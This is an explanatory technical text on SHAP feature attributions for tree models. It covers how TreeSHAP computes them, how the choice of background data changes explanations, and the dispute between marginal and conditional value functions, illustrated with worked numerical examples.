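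Tree software has traditionally reported other importance scores, which depend on the splits. Here Model A splits on fever first and then on cough in both branches, while Model B splits on cough first and then on fever. The table compares the scores, with gain measured as a reduction in mean squared error:

| Score | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
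| SHAP, this patient | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas, this patient | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Gain, all patients | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average absolute SHAP value, all patients | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

The Saabas method follows the patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. In Model A, the average goes from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split. Gain is the total reduction in prediction error from a feature's splits. We assume here that the trees predict all four types perfectly.

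The models' outputs differ only in that cough matters more in Model B. Yet all three split-based scores for cough are lower there, and all three rank it below fever. These scores depend on which feature the tree happens to split on first. The Saabas method is in effect a Shapley calculation that uses a single order of the features instead of averaging over all orders. The SHAP library has offered it as a fast approximation, with a warning in the documentation that it gives too much weight to lower splits.

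Lundberg and colleagues also showed Model A's tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. Most often, people split it equally. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, which is what the Saabas method does. This is weak evidence for SHAP, since someone who hadn't thought much about the tree would also choose an equal split. Model B would have been a harder test.

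### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every coalition

The paths from the top of a decision tree to its leaves make it feasible to compute exact Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can read these paths in a single pass over the leaves.

The slow way is to send the patient down the tree once for every coalition. At a split on a known feature, we follow the patient's value. At a split on an absent feature, we follow both branches and weight each one by the share of training cases that took it. The weighted average of the leaves is the value of the coalition. With T trees, at most L leaves in each tree and M features, this takes O(TL2^M) time. (The O means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the expression in brackets, or more slowly.)

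TreeSHAP works leaf by leaf. For any coalition, the weight that reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on its path. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the patient's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. For an absent feature, it is the share of training cases that took the branch towards the leaf. Features that are not on the path don't affect the leaf's weight, so the algorithm can ignore them.

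Model A has only one nonzero leaf, with a value of 80 and two features on its path. Each feature has a factor of 1 if it is known and 0.5 if it isn't. To find the fever's attribution, we average the cough's factor over the two orders, which gives 0.75. Making the fever known raises its factor from 0.5 to 1, so its attribution is 80 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 30, as before.

A longer path has many more coalitions, but the Shapley formula gives all coalitions of the same size the same weight. TreeSHAP therefore keeps one running total for each size:

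1. It starts at the top of the tree with the empty coalition, which has a weight of 1.
2. At each split on a new feature, it updates the totals. Every coalition so far now has one version with the new feature and one without it. The version with the feature moves up one size and is multiplied by the factor for a known feature. The other stays at its size and is multiplied by the factor for an absent one.
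3. If the path splits on the same feature again, the algorithm undoes that feature's earlier update and repeats it with the combined factors.
4. At a leaf, it undoes each feature's update in turn. This gives the totals for coalitions without that feature, which it combines using the Shapley weights. It multiplies the result by the value of the leaf and by the difference between the feature's two factors.
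5. It adds up the results over all leaves and all trees, which linearity permits.

If the deepest tree has D splits on its longest path, undoing one feature takes at most about D steps, and a leaf has at most D features to undo. For T trees with at most L leaves each, the total time is therefore O(TLD²), as Lundberg and colleagues state. This formula does not include the number of features in the dataset.

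A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features has at most 1,024 leaves per tree, so the slow method would need about 10³⁶ steps and TreeSHAP about 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a prediction from an XGBoost model of this size takes 0.08 seconds. XGBoost is a widely used library that builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

### Stored counts or an explicit background

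The version just described is called path-dependent TreeSHAP. It needs no separate set of reference inputs, because the trained tree already stores how many training cases reached each node. But the share of cases that follow each branch is calculated only from those that reached the split, so it depends on the splits above it. This makes no difference for the two models above, where fever and cough are independent. If features are correlated, the result can depend on how the tree's splits are arranged.

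We can see this by changing the mix of patients while keeping Model A. Suppose that 40% have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. The average score is now 32. Half the patients have a fever, and 80% of those also have a cough.

If the tree splits on fever first, knowing only the fever gives 0.8 × 80 = 64. Knowing only the cough gives 0.5 × 80 = 40, because the first split sends half the cases each way regardless of the cough. The attributions are 36 for fever and 12 for cough. If the tree splits on cough first, they are 12 for fever and 36 for cough. Both trees have the same training data and produce the same output for every patient. The marginal and exact conditional value functions both give 24 to each symptom.

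Lundberg and colleagues presented the path-dependent method as a way to estimate the conditional value function, but in the fever-first tree it gives 40 for a known cough where the true conditional value is 64. Filom, in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, also gives a pair of trees that compute the same function and get different feature rankings from path-dependent TreeSHAP. Marginal Shapley values avoid this because they depend only on the model's outputs and the background. So the path-dependent version averages over all orders of the features, yet can still be affected by the order of the splits. (Whether the marginal or the conditional value function is the right one for correlated features is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

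The other version, interventional TreeSHAP, computes the marginal values for an explicit background. It appeared in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), by Lundberg and a larger group of researchers. It compares the input with one reference at a time, which makes the calculation at each leaf simple. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give an example with a leaf worth 4:

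| Condition on the path | Patient | Reference | What the leaf requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 55 | 35 | 60 | Age known |
| Sugar at least 75 | 60 | 80 | Sugar absent |
| Cholesterol below 210 | 200 | 180 | Nothing |

The mixed input reaches this leaf only if age comes from the patient and sugar comes from the reference. If age switches to the patient's value first, it adds 4, and switching sugar then removes the 4. If sugar switches first, neither feature adds anything. Averaged over the two orders, this leaf contributes 2 to age's attribution, −2 to sugar's and 0 to cholesterol's.

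*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the preprint of the 2020 paper, gives the running time as O(TRL) for R references and uses 200 of them. For trees of depth 6, D² is 36, so the explicit background takes roughly five or six times as many steps. At depth 16, D² is 256 and the difference disappears, if we ignore constant factors. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) later gave a proof that the algorithm is correct, which the original paper had not included.

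SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 random references. Since version 0.47, the library has by default used the interventional version if the user supplies reference data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get different attributions from the same model if only one of them supplies reference data. Only the interventional version can explain probabilities directly. For a typical XGBoost classifier, the default attributions add up to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

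### What the mortality model revealed

The main medical example in the 2020 paper uses NHANES I, a health survey of the US population from the early 1970s. The data cover 14,407 people and 79 features, including age, sex, blood pressure and laboratory tests, with about twenty years of follow-up. The researchers used XGBoost to fit a Cox model, which predicts the logarithm of each person's risk of death relative to other people's. An attribution of 0.69 therefore doubles the predicted risk, and one of −0.69 halves it.

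Many laboratory tests had attributions close to zero for most people and large positive ones for a few. A ranking over the whole population would have hidden this pattern, which was one of the main findings. A test like this ranks low on average but can be the main reason for a particular person's high predicted risk. The rare large effects raised the predicted risk of an early death, and hardly any test result led the model to predict an unusually long life.

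People with the same blood pressure also received different attributions for it. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. To separate this effect from that of blood pressure alone, the researchers used SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018. For two features, we take the value when both are known, subtract the two values when only one is known, and add back the average prediction. Model A gives 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom gets half of this, so its attribution of 30 consists of 10 from the interaction and 20 of its own. In Model B the interaction is also 20, and the cough's own part rises to 25. Using the same method, the researchers found that the difference in predicted risk between men and women varied with age and peaked at around 60.

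These findings describe the model. High blood pressure in a young person may be a sign of another illness, and the attribution would then include some of that illness's effect on mortality. A doctor therefore can't use the attribution to estimate how much the risk would fall if the patient took medication.

A linear model's slopes would have been easy to read, so the researchers also tested what people give up by choosing one. They simulated outcomes whose dependence on body mass index was increasingly nonlinear. As the nonlinearity grew, the linear model put more weight on features that had played no part in generating the outcomes, which made its slopes more misleading about the data.

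The researchers checked the new algorithm against brute-force calculations and compared explanation methods on 21 measures. Eighteen of these were tests that keep or remove the top-ranked features, like those Erion and colleagues used for neural networks, and the other three measured running time, completeness and consistency. TreeSHAP did well overall. The brute-force check is the more convincing test of the algorithm, because the keep-and-remove tests again favour SHAP-type methods. A user study again found that how people divided credit in simple examples agreed with Shapley values. This supports the rule for dividing credit but doesn't test whether the mortality model is right.

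*Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*, a later study by members of the same group, uses another set of gradient-boosted trees. Its attributions add up to log-odds instead of the logarithm of relative risk, so the numbers from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Faster algorithms

Researchers have since improved both versions. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reviews the improvements to the path-dependent version. FastTreeSHAP v2 reduces the factor D² to D, but its preparation time grows exponentially with depth. GPUTreeSHAP runs the original calculation in parallel on graphics processors. Linear TreeSHAP rewrites the calculation with polynomials and is fast, but rounding errors can make its results unreliable. TreeGrad-Shap avoids that problem, but the computation it needs still grows with the number of different features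 on a path.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses the fact from the previous section that we can get a Shapley value by switching features on at random. If each of the other features is known with probability p, learning about the fever in Model A adds 20 + 20p on average. This is 20 if the cough is never known and 40 if it is always known. The average over all p from 0 to 1 is 30, which is the fever's Shapley value.

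For a longer path, the expression is a higher-degree polynomial in p. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, finds its exact average from a few well-chosen values of p. One value, p = 0.5, is enough for Model A. Eight are enough for a path with up to 16 different features, and Wettenstein and colleagues found that in practice eight also gave results accurate to the limit of ordinary computer precision for deeper trees. Because eight values are enough, the work per split no longer grows with depth.

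On 12 XGBoost models, their program was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and between 1.84 and 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP on graphics processors. The developers took these measurements themselves, and the smallest gain, on ordinary processors, is negligible. XGBoost's maintainers have merged the version for ordinary processors for the release after 3.2.0, and the method is also in the source code of shapiq, another explanation library. The method computes the same path-dependent values as TreeSHAP, so the two arrangements of the fever-and-cough tree would still get opposite rankings.

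Speed improvements have been larger for calculations that use an explicit background. Comparing every input with every reference repeats work, because many references behave identically on the path to a given leaf. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, records which splits on the path send each reference towards the leaf and which send it away. It then counts how many references share each pattern and does the Shapley calculation for each pattern instead of each reference. For n inputs and m references, the running time grows with n + m instead of n × m, as it did with an earlier algorithm, PLTreeSHAP.

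Nadel and Wettenstein explained 3 million inputs against 5 million references. Comparing every input with every reference would have required 15 trillion comparisons. WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, while the best earlier method took 44 minutes. For shallow trees, computing time is no longer a good reason to prefer the stored counts to a deliberately chosen background.

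Deep trees are harder because the number of combinations to prepare for each leaf grows quickly with depth. Each feature on the path may have to be known, may have to be absent or may make no difference, so a tree of depth D has up to 3^D combinations per leaf. The running-time formula in *Woodelf++* (2026) contains this factor, which is 729 at depth 6 and about 43 million at depth 16. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts the method to deep trees. Depth can also make rounding errors worse. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses completeness to check for these errors on models with trees up to 100 splits deep. In its benchmark, a method counts as broken if its attributions miss the correct total by more than 0.0001.

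## One prediction explained against four backgrounds

Interventional TreeSHAP requires a set of reference inputs, called the background, and changing this set can change the explanation of a prediction. *Explaining a simple OR function*, a worked example in the SHAP documentation, shows this by explaining the same model's prediction for the same input against different backgrounds. The example is loosely based on the Titanic, where women and children had priority in the evacuation. Its two features are whether a person is young and whether the person is female, and everyone survives except adult men. An XGBoost model trained on 40,000 simulated people reproduces this rule almost perfectly. The example explains the model's prediction for a young boy, which is 1 (survival).

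The four types of person are equally common in the simulated population. Three of the four types survive, so the average prediction is 0.75 and the gap to explain is 0.25. If we know only that the boy is young, the output is 1 for every reference, so v is 1. If we know only that he isn't female, the output is 1 for the half of the references who are young, so v is 0.5. If we know both, v is 1. Being young therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.375. Not being female adds −0.25 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of −0.125.

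For the other backgrounds it is quicker to compare the boy with one reference at a time and then average:

| Reference | Prediction | Young | Not female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult man | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adult woman | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Boy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Young woman | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The boy's sex only matters in the comparison with an adult woman. If we change her sex first, she becomes an adult man and the output drops to 0, and then making him young brings it back to 1. If we change her age first, neither change has any effect. So if adult men make up a share p of the background and adult women a share q, the attributions are p + q/2 for being young and −q/2 for not being female. This gives all four answers:

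| Background | p | q | Young | Not female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Non-survivors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Survivors | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Young women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions in the survivors' row aren't zero, even though the boy's prediction equals the average and there is no gap to explain. This is because some of the survivors are adult women, who survived because of their sex, while the boy survived because of his age.

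In the first row, the −0.125 for the boy's sex comes from the orders in which his sex becomes known before his age. The documentation mentions a possible objection that his sex should have no effect, since we already know he is young. That is true when his age is held at its actual value.

### The figures in the documentation

The current edition of the notebook prints 0.385 and −0.145 instead of 0.375 and −0.125, with an average prediction of 0.76, although the heading describes the background as the training set. By the formula above, these are the exact results for a background with 24% adult men and 29% adult women. The share of adult women among 40,000 random people would hardly ever be more than one percentage point away from 25%, while a difference of four points is ordinary among 100 people.

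According to the documentation, SHAP's masker, the component that fills in absent features, samples 100 rows from any larger background unless the user raises the limit. The printed attributions for the survivors, 0.14 and −0.14, also fit a sample of 100 rows that includes 28 adult women.

An older edition of SHAP's notebook prints 0.3761 and −0.1268, with an average of 0.7507. In that edition, the share of adult women works out to 25.36% of everyone, which would be 33.78% of the survivors. Half of that is 0.1689, the figure the old edition prints for the survivors, so both calculations probably used all the rows. The same check fails for the current edition because each background is a separate sample. Its first background would imply 0.19 for the survivors instead of 0.14.

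Users may not notice the thinning. CloseChoice (2024) proposed adding a warning to the library in *improve transparency concerning background samples*. Another participant thought that thinning happens in most runs and that a visible warning would be excessive. A third reported that the tree explainer cut the background to 100 rows whatever they tried. CloseChoice replied that this shouldn't happen, but the figures in the current notebook suggest that it does.

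### Flipping one feature at a time

A tree model has no useful slope. For a yes/no feature, the closest substitute for the slope is the change in output when the feature is flipped. If the boy were an adult, the output would fall from 1 to 0. If he were a girl, it would stay at 1. So age gets 1 and sex gets 0, the same as their attributions against non-survivors.

This is because the boy differs from an adult man only in his age, so comparing him with the non-survivors amounts to that one flip. This doesn't hold for everybody. A young woman survives whichever of her two features we flip, so both flips give 0, but her attributions against the non-survivors are 0.5 and 0.5. The zeros are correct as predictions, since she would still have survived as an adult or as a boy. But someone who read them as importance would wrongly conclude that neither her age nor her sex had anything to do with her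 survival.

### "Why this rather than what?"

All four rows of the table are correct Shapley values, but each is the answer to a different question. With the whole population as the background, we explain how the boy differs from a typical person. With the non-survivors as the background, we explain why he lived rather than died, which is probably what most people want to know.

Merrick and Taly base their general advice on this and on research in psychology, according to which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and what counts as normal depends on who is asking. They therefore want whoever needs the explanation to choose the references deliberately rather than leave them as a technical setting. Their procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", begins by putting the question in the form "why this prediction rather than those?", which determines the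 references. The second step estimates the attributions against each reference, and the third summarises them.

They try it on a model that predicts whether borrowers of Lending Club, an American lending company, will default. One applicant has a high income but a predicted risk of 0.28, which is too high for a loan. The table shows the attributions against all applicants and against only the accepted ones:

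| Feature | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The recently opened accounts are the main reason either way. But the applicant would conclude from the first column that credit score, income and debts played no part in the refusal. Many of the other applicants were also refused, so comparing this person with all of them partly hides what separates this person from those who got a loan.

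The choice of background can also change the sign of a feature's attribution. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explain another credit model's prediction for a customer who defaulted despite a middling predicted risk. Monthly income is the most important feature against all customers, but against other defaulters it matters less than the number of late payments and the share of available credit in use. The attribution for the share of credit in use is positive against all customers and negative against defaulters. They recommend the defaulters as the background, because the bank wants to know why the model failed to give this customer a higher risk. Using the customers who repaid as the background gives nearly the same explanation as using all customers, because most customers repaid.

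Another example is a model that predicts the market value of the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin from his ratings in a football video game, including 82 for reflexes. Compared with all players, this rating raises his predicted value more than any other feature, because outfield players have poor goalkeeping reflexes. Compared with other goalkeepers, it still raises the prediction, but by less. Compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, it lowers the prediction, because their reflexes are even better.

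For a player who wants to know how to raise his value, Woźnica and colleagues prefer the last comparison, which shows where he falls short of the best. But to find out how much a few more points for reflexes would be worth, he should change that rating and run the model again, as Woźnica and colleagues also do. That result doesn't depend on any background.

Whoever selects the background rows can alter how important a feature appears.

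### The usual choices

Most analysts use the training data, or a random sample from it, as the background. The attributions then explain why a prediction differs from the model's average prediction. This is a sensible default if the training data resemble the people of interest, but some software draws the sample from elsewhere. If the user supplies no background, the R package kernelshap takes 200 random rows from the inputs being explained, provided there are enough. If someone submits a batch of refused applicants, the package compares each of them with other refused applicants, so the same person could get a different explanation in a different batch.

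A second choice is to group the data into clusters and use only the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, which saves a lot of computation. According to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, Amazon's explanation service does some form of clustering by default. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes this from using random rows, which gives an estimate of the attributions for the full training data. Cluster centres define a different background, with different Shapley values. In the survival example, four clusters would reproduce the four types of people, so the attributions would not change. With only two clusters, at least one centre would be a mixture of types that matches no real person.

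When the background is a single average input, SHAP explains why the prediction differs from the one for a person with average features. In the survival data, this person is half young and half female, but a decision tree has to treat them as either young or not when it splits on age, and as either female or male when it splits on sex.

With a baseline of zeros, the attributions depend on how the data is coded. In the survival example, two zeros describe an adult man, so the boy's attributions are 1 and 0. If the columns were "adult" and "male", two zeros would describe a girl and both attributions would be 0, even though the people and the predictions are the same. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral point, and that choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

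The remaining option is to choose a group that fits the question, such as the accepted applicants or the best goalkeepers. AWS gives the example of a rejected college applicant, whom we might compare with applicants of similar demographics. The group can also be artificial. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) generates counterfactuals, which are altered copies of the input that get a different prediction.

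The same guide suggests setting the baseline's demographic attributes, and any other features that nobody can act on, to the applicant's own values, so that the analysis concentrates on the remaining features. The features set this way then get an attribution of 0 however the model uses them, as black pixels do against a black baseline. The result may be useful to an applicant who wants to know how their grades affected the prediction, but it can't show whether the college discriminates. A reader who doesn't know how the analyst set the baseline could easily take the zeros as evidence that the college doesn't discriminate.

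### A background of average predictions

Hentschel (2026) argues in a July working paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, that one background should be the standard. To explain why the model gives this output rather than its average output, he proposes a background made up only of real inputs whose predictions are close to that average. He calls these inputs prediction-neutral.

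The construction is simple for a model with one output:

1. Calculate the average prediction over the training data.
2. Take a fixed number of training inputs, say 100, whose predictions are closest to it.
3. If the average prediction of these inputs is slightly too high or too low, shift the range of predictions from which they come until the error is as small as possible.
4. Pass the selected inputs to SHAP as the background.

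The full training data have the same average prediction, so the attributions add up to the same total in both cases (apart from any error left after step 3). But the full data's average comes from a mix of high and low predictions, whereas the prediction for every neutral input is close to the average.

Hentschel's first example is a function of two independent features, each with a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

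f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 − 1)² + x_2

The prediction at the average input, (0, 0), is 1, but the average prediction is 2, because the square averages 1 + 1 and x_2 averages 0. Attributions with a baseline of (0, 0) would therefore explain the difference from 1 instead of from 2, and more data would not fix this.

There is no interaction between the features, so each attribution is the feature's own term minus the average of that term in the background. Hentschel computes the attributions for a million inputs and five backgrounds. The table shows their averages with the sign and without it:

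| Background | Average prediction | x_1, signed | x_2, signed | x_1, absolute | x_2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One artificial neutral point | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| 100 random inputs | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| 100 simulated neutral inputs | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.53 | 1.71 | 0.91 |
| 101 real neutral inputs | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 | 1.71 | 0.92 |

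(The five rows all imply that the million inputs had an average prediction of 2.06. With that many draws it should be within about 0.01 of 2, so something in the simulation doesn't match its description. Since the discrepancy is the same in every row, it doesn't affect the comparison.)

The second row shows why Hentschel wants a group of inputs instead of a single neutral point. Its figures fit the point (1.62, 1.62), which has a prediction of 2 but lies far from most of the data. The point (−0.62, −0.62) also has a prediction of 2. Both baselines are perfectly neutral, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the input (0, 0). The first gives attributions of 0.62 and −1.62, and the second gives −1.62 and 0.62.

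The last two rows are almost the same. The simulated inputs come from the true distribution of the features, which we know here but usually don't in practice. Selecting real inputs doesn't require knowing that distribution.

The table doesn't include the whole population as a background, although that is the obvious rival. We can work out the result for the input (0, 0):

| Measure | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
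| Attribution, whole population | −1 | 0 |
| Attribution, real neutral inputs | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Slope | −2 | 1 |

Both attributions add up to −1, the difference between this prediction and the average. With the whole population, x_2 gets 0 because its value is exactly average. With the neutral inputs it gets −0.56, because an input usually needs an above-average x_2 to reach a prediction of 2. For example, if x_1 is 0, x_2 has to be 1. The slope is the same in both cases and shows that raising x_2 would raise the output. (For a linear model with normally distributed features, the two backgrounds would agree, because the neutral inputs would have average features on average.)

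The second example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels, with a test accuracy of 98%. It has ten scores, one for each digit, so a neutral image must be close to the average on all of them at once. Hentschel measures how far each background's average scores are from the overall average, in standardised units:

| Background | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|
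| Black image | 2.13 |
| Average image | 0.83 |
| 100 simulated images | 0.28 |
| 100 random training images | 0.27 |
| 100 selected training images | 0.16 |

Hentschel's background does best, and it is the same every time, whereas a new random sample changes the attributions somewhat. These are advantages if the background is limited to 100 images. But the good result is unsurprising, because his method selects for closeness to the average. The whole training set would have a distance of 0 by definition, without any selection. The typical size of the attributions hardly differs between the last three backgrounds, and Hentschel doesn't test whether his helps anyone understand the network better.

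### Is any background canonical?

Hentschel's method is well defined and uses real inputs, and "why this prediction rather than a middling one?" is a reasonable question. A lender might well want to compare a risky borrower with borrowers of average risk. But calling the method "canonical" is a stronger claim, and the argument for it is weaker.

A whole-population background also explains why a prediction differs from the average. The attributions for (0, 0) add up to the same total with either background, and both sets satisfy all the Shapley properties. Hentschel objects that with the whole-population background, each feature's signed attributions average to zero across the population, which hides some of the structure. That seems natural for a comparison with everyone, and readers can still examine the individual attributions. With his neutral group as the background, x_2 lowers the prediction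 by 0.56 for the average person, which is correct relative to that group but might puzzle someone who thinks of the group as typical.

In the survival example, the average prediction is 0.75, but the model only predicts 0 or 1, so nobody is neutral. The survivors are closest, but with them as the background, the boy's attributions are 1/6 and −1/6, which add up to 0 instead of the 0.25 we wanted to explain. For data with few neutral inputs, Hentschel recommends widening the range and reporting the remaining error. Here, widening it far enough to include the non-survivors would move the background back towards the whole population.

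He also acknowledges in an appendix that other questions need other backgrounds. To explain why a classifier output yes rather than no, he would use inputs close to the boundary between the two. To explain why an image is a 5 rather than a 9, he would use images that the network has difficulty classifying as one or the other, and he would use different images for "5 rather than 4". This is close to Merrick and Taly's position that the question should be chosen before the background. Their position seems the better one, and under it his background is a good candidate for one particular question.

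### Checking and reporting the choice

Some references can be irrelevant even to a clear question. Merrick and Taly explain why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning over $50,000 a year. In one background, they drew every feature's value uniformly from its whole range, which gave most of the references capital gains. The person had none, so capital gains received nearly all the attribution, −0.79. But over 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains either, and against the real data the attribution to capital gains was only −0.03.

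Merrick and Taly suggest grouping the references by the attributions they produce, to separate attributions that cancel out in the average, like those for the hour of the day in the bicycle model. In that model, the hour added 140 rentals relative to a group with an average prediction of 28, but subtracted 247 relative to a group with an average of 375. The prediction was for nine in the evening, so both numbers make sense if the first group is mostly quiet hours and the second mostly busy ones. Merrick and Taly used five groups, a number they describe as arbitrary. More groups make the explanation more precise but longer.

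In some fields, certain backgrounds are impossible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to neural networks that solve physical equations, where some quantities, such as a material's density, can never be zero. It recommends using the mean in such cases. Choosing a zero or mean baseline made no meaningful difference to the explanations' faithfulness on two problems. However, each explanation was tested against its own baseline, so two equally faithful maps could still look quite different. *OperatorSHAP* therefore recommends publishing the baseline with the attributions.

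## Two correlated features, one of which the model ignores

Even after choosing a background, an analyst has to decide whether to draw the absent features from it regardless of the known ones (the marginal value function) or given the known ones (the conditional value function). The two agree if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show how they differ otherwise. The model has two yes/no features and uses only the first:

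f(x_1, x_2) = x_1

The two features are always equal, and each is 1 with probability 0.5. For example, x_1 could be whether a borrower owns a home and x_2 whether the borrower pays property tax, in a place where all homeowners pay it and nobody else does. The input is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the gap to explain is 0.5.

Both value functions give 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 when x_1 is known. They differ only when x_2 alone is known. The marginal function still averages the output over x_1 values from the whole background, so it gives 0.5. The conditional function averages only over the references who pay the tax, all of whom own homes, so it gives 1.

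| Measure | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal attribution | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional attribution | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds the whole 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. If the data contained ten identical columns instead of two, each would get 0.05. A conditional attribution therefore depends on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation, even if the model ignores the extra ones.

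The same thing happens with weaker correlations. Suppose both features have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. If only x_2 is known, the expected value of x_1 is r times x_2. So x_2 adds r × x_2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

φ_1 = x_1 − r x_2 / 2

φ_2 = r x_2 / 2

The marginal attributions are x_1 and 0 for any correlation r. When r = 0.8 and the input is (1, 2), the conditional attributions are 0.2 for the feature that determines the model's output and 0.8 for the feature it ignores.

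### Credit for an unused feature

Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a serious fault, because they want an attribution method to give zero to any feature that can never change the model's output. In their example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, seven of which were given a weight of zero in fitting. The conditional method gave all seven non-zero attributions. They worry mainly about fairness audits, where a conditional explanation could make it look as if a lender's model used a forbidden feature even though it didn't.

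This is consistent with the null-player property, which concerns the value function rather than the model. Although x_2 never affects f, learning x_2 raises the conditional v from 0.5 to 1, so x_2 is not a null player.

Conditional attributions can also mislead about a feature the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi give the function 100x_1 + x_2, with three equally common inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second feature gets an attribution of about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1), even though raising x_2 always raises the output. This happens because x_2 = 0 occurs only with x_1 = 1, which adds 100 to the output.

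Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the marginal version is the right quantity, not just an approximation to the conditional one, as Lundberg and Lee had presented it. They distinguish a feature of the real world from the number entered into the program. Owning a home and paying property tax go together in the world, but we can change either number in the program without changing the other. To find the effect of setting x_2 to 1, we should set it and draw x_1 from its usual distribution, which is what the marginal value function does. We don't need to know what causes what in the real world, only that the program's inputs cause its output. Conditioning on x_2 = 1 instead gives the output to expect after we observe that someone pays the tax.

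They also ran experiments with simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements, in which the marginal estimates came closer to the correct attributions. But they used linear models and defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean. This is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

### Impossible inputs

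Marginal values also have a drawback, because combining a borrower's features with a reference's can produce an impossible input. In our example, when one feature is known, half of these composite inputs describe nonexistent people who own a home and pay no property tax, or the reverse. These inputs do no harm here because the model ignores x_2, but they can in other models.

A second model gives the same output as the first for every real borrower but returns 10 for the impossible input (0, 1). With only x_2 known, the marginal average is now (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. The marginal attributions for an ordinary borrower's prediction therefore become −2 for x_1 and 2.5 for x_2, because they depend on an output that no borrower gets. The conditional attributions are still 0.25 each.

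*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) attributes the objection about impossible inputs to Christopher Frye and colleagues. The objection is strong for trained models, because the training data don't determine the output for combinations that never occur. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland worked on ways to estimate conditional values instead of marginal ones. A defender of marginal values can reply that the second model does return 10 for (0, 1). That is worth knowing if someone might enter the data wrongly, but it is a poor explanation of why a real homeowner got a 1.

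### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues reply to both sides that the choice depends on whether we want to explain a particular model or the data it was trained on. They illustrate this with three real datasets.

One example uses a later round of the NHANES survey, with 25,535 people. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The marginal attribution for body mass index was zero. When body mass index was included in the conditional explanation, it received some of the credit and the other features received less.

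Sundararajan and Najmi would call this an error, but Chen and colleagues see a use for it. A lender might remove a protected attribute while the model goes on using other features that stand in for it, and a conditional attribution for the removed attribute could reveal this. The two sides have different legal questions in mind. If the rule is that the software must not use the attribute, the marginal zero is the relevant number. If the rule is that decisions must not vary with the attribute, the zero is no reassurance at all. (Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.)

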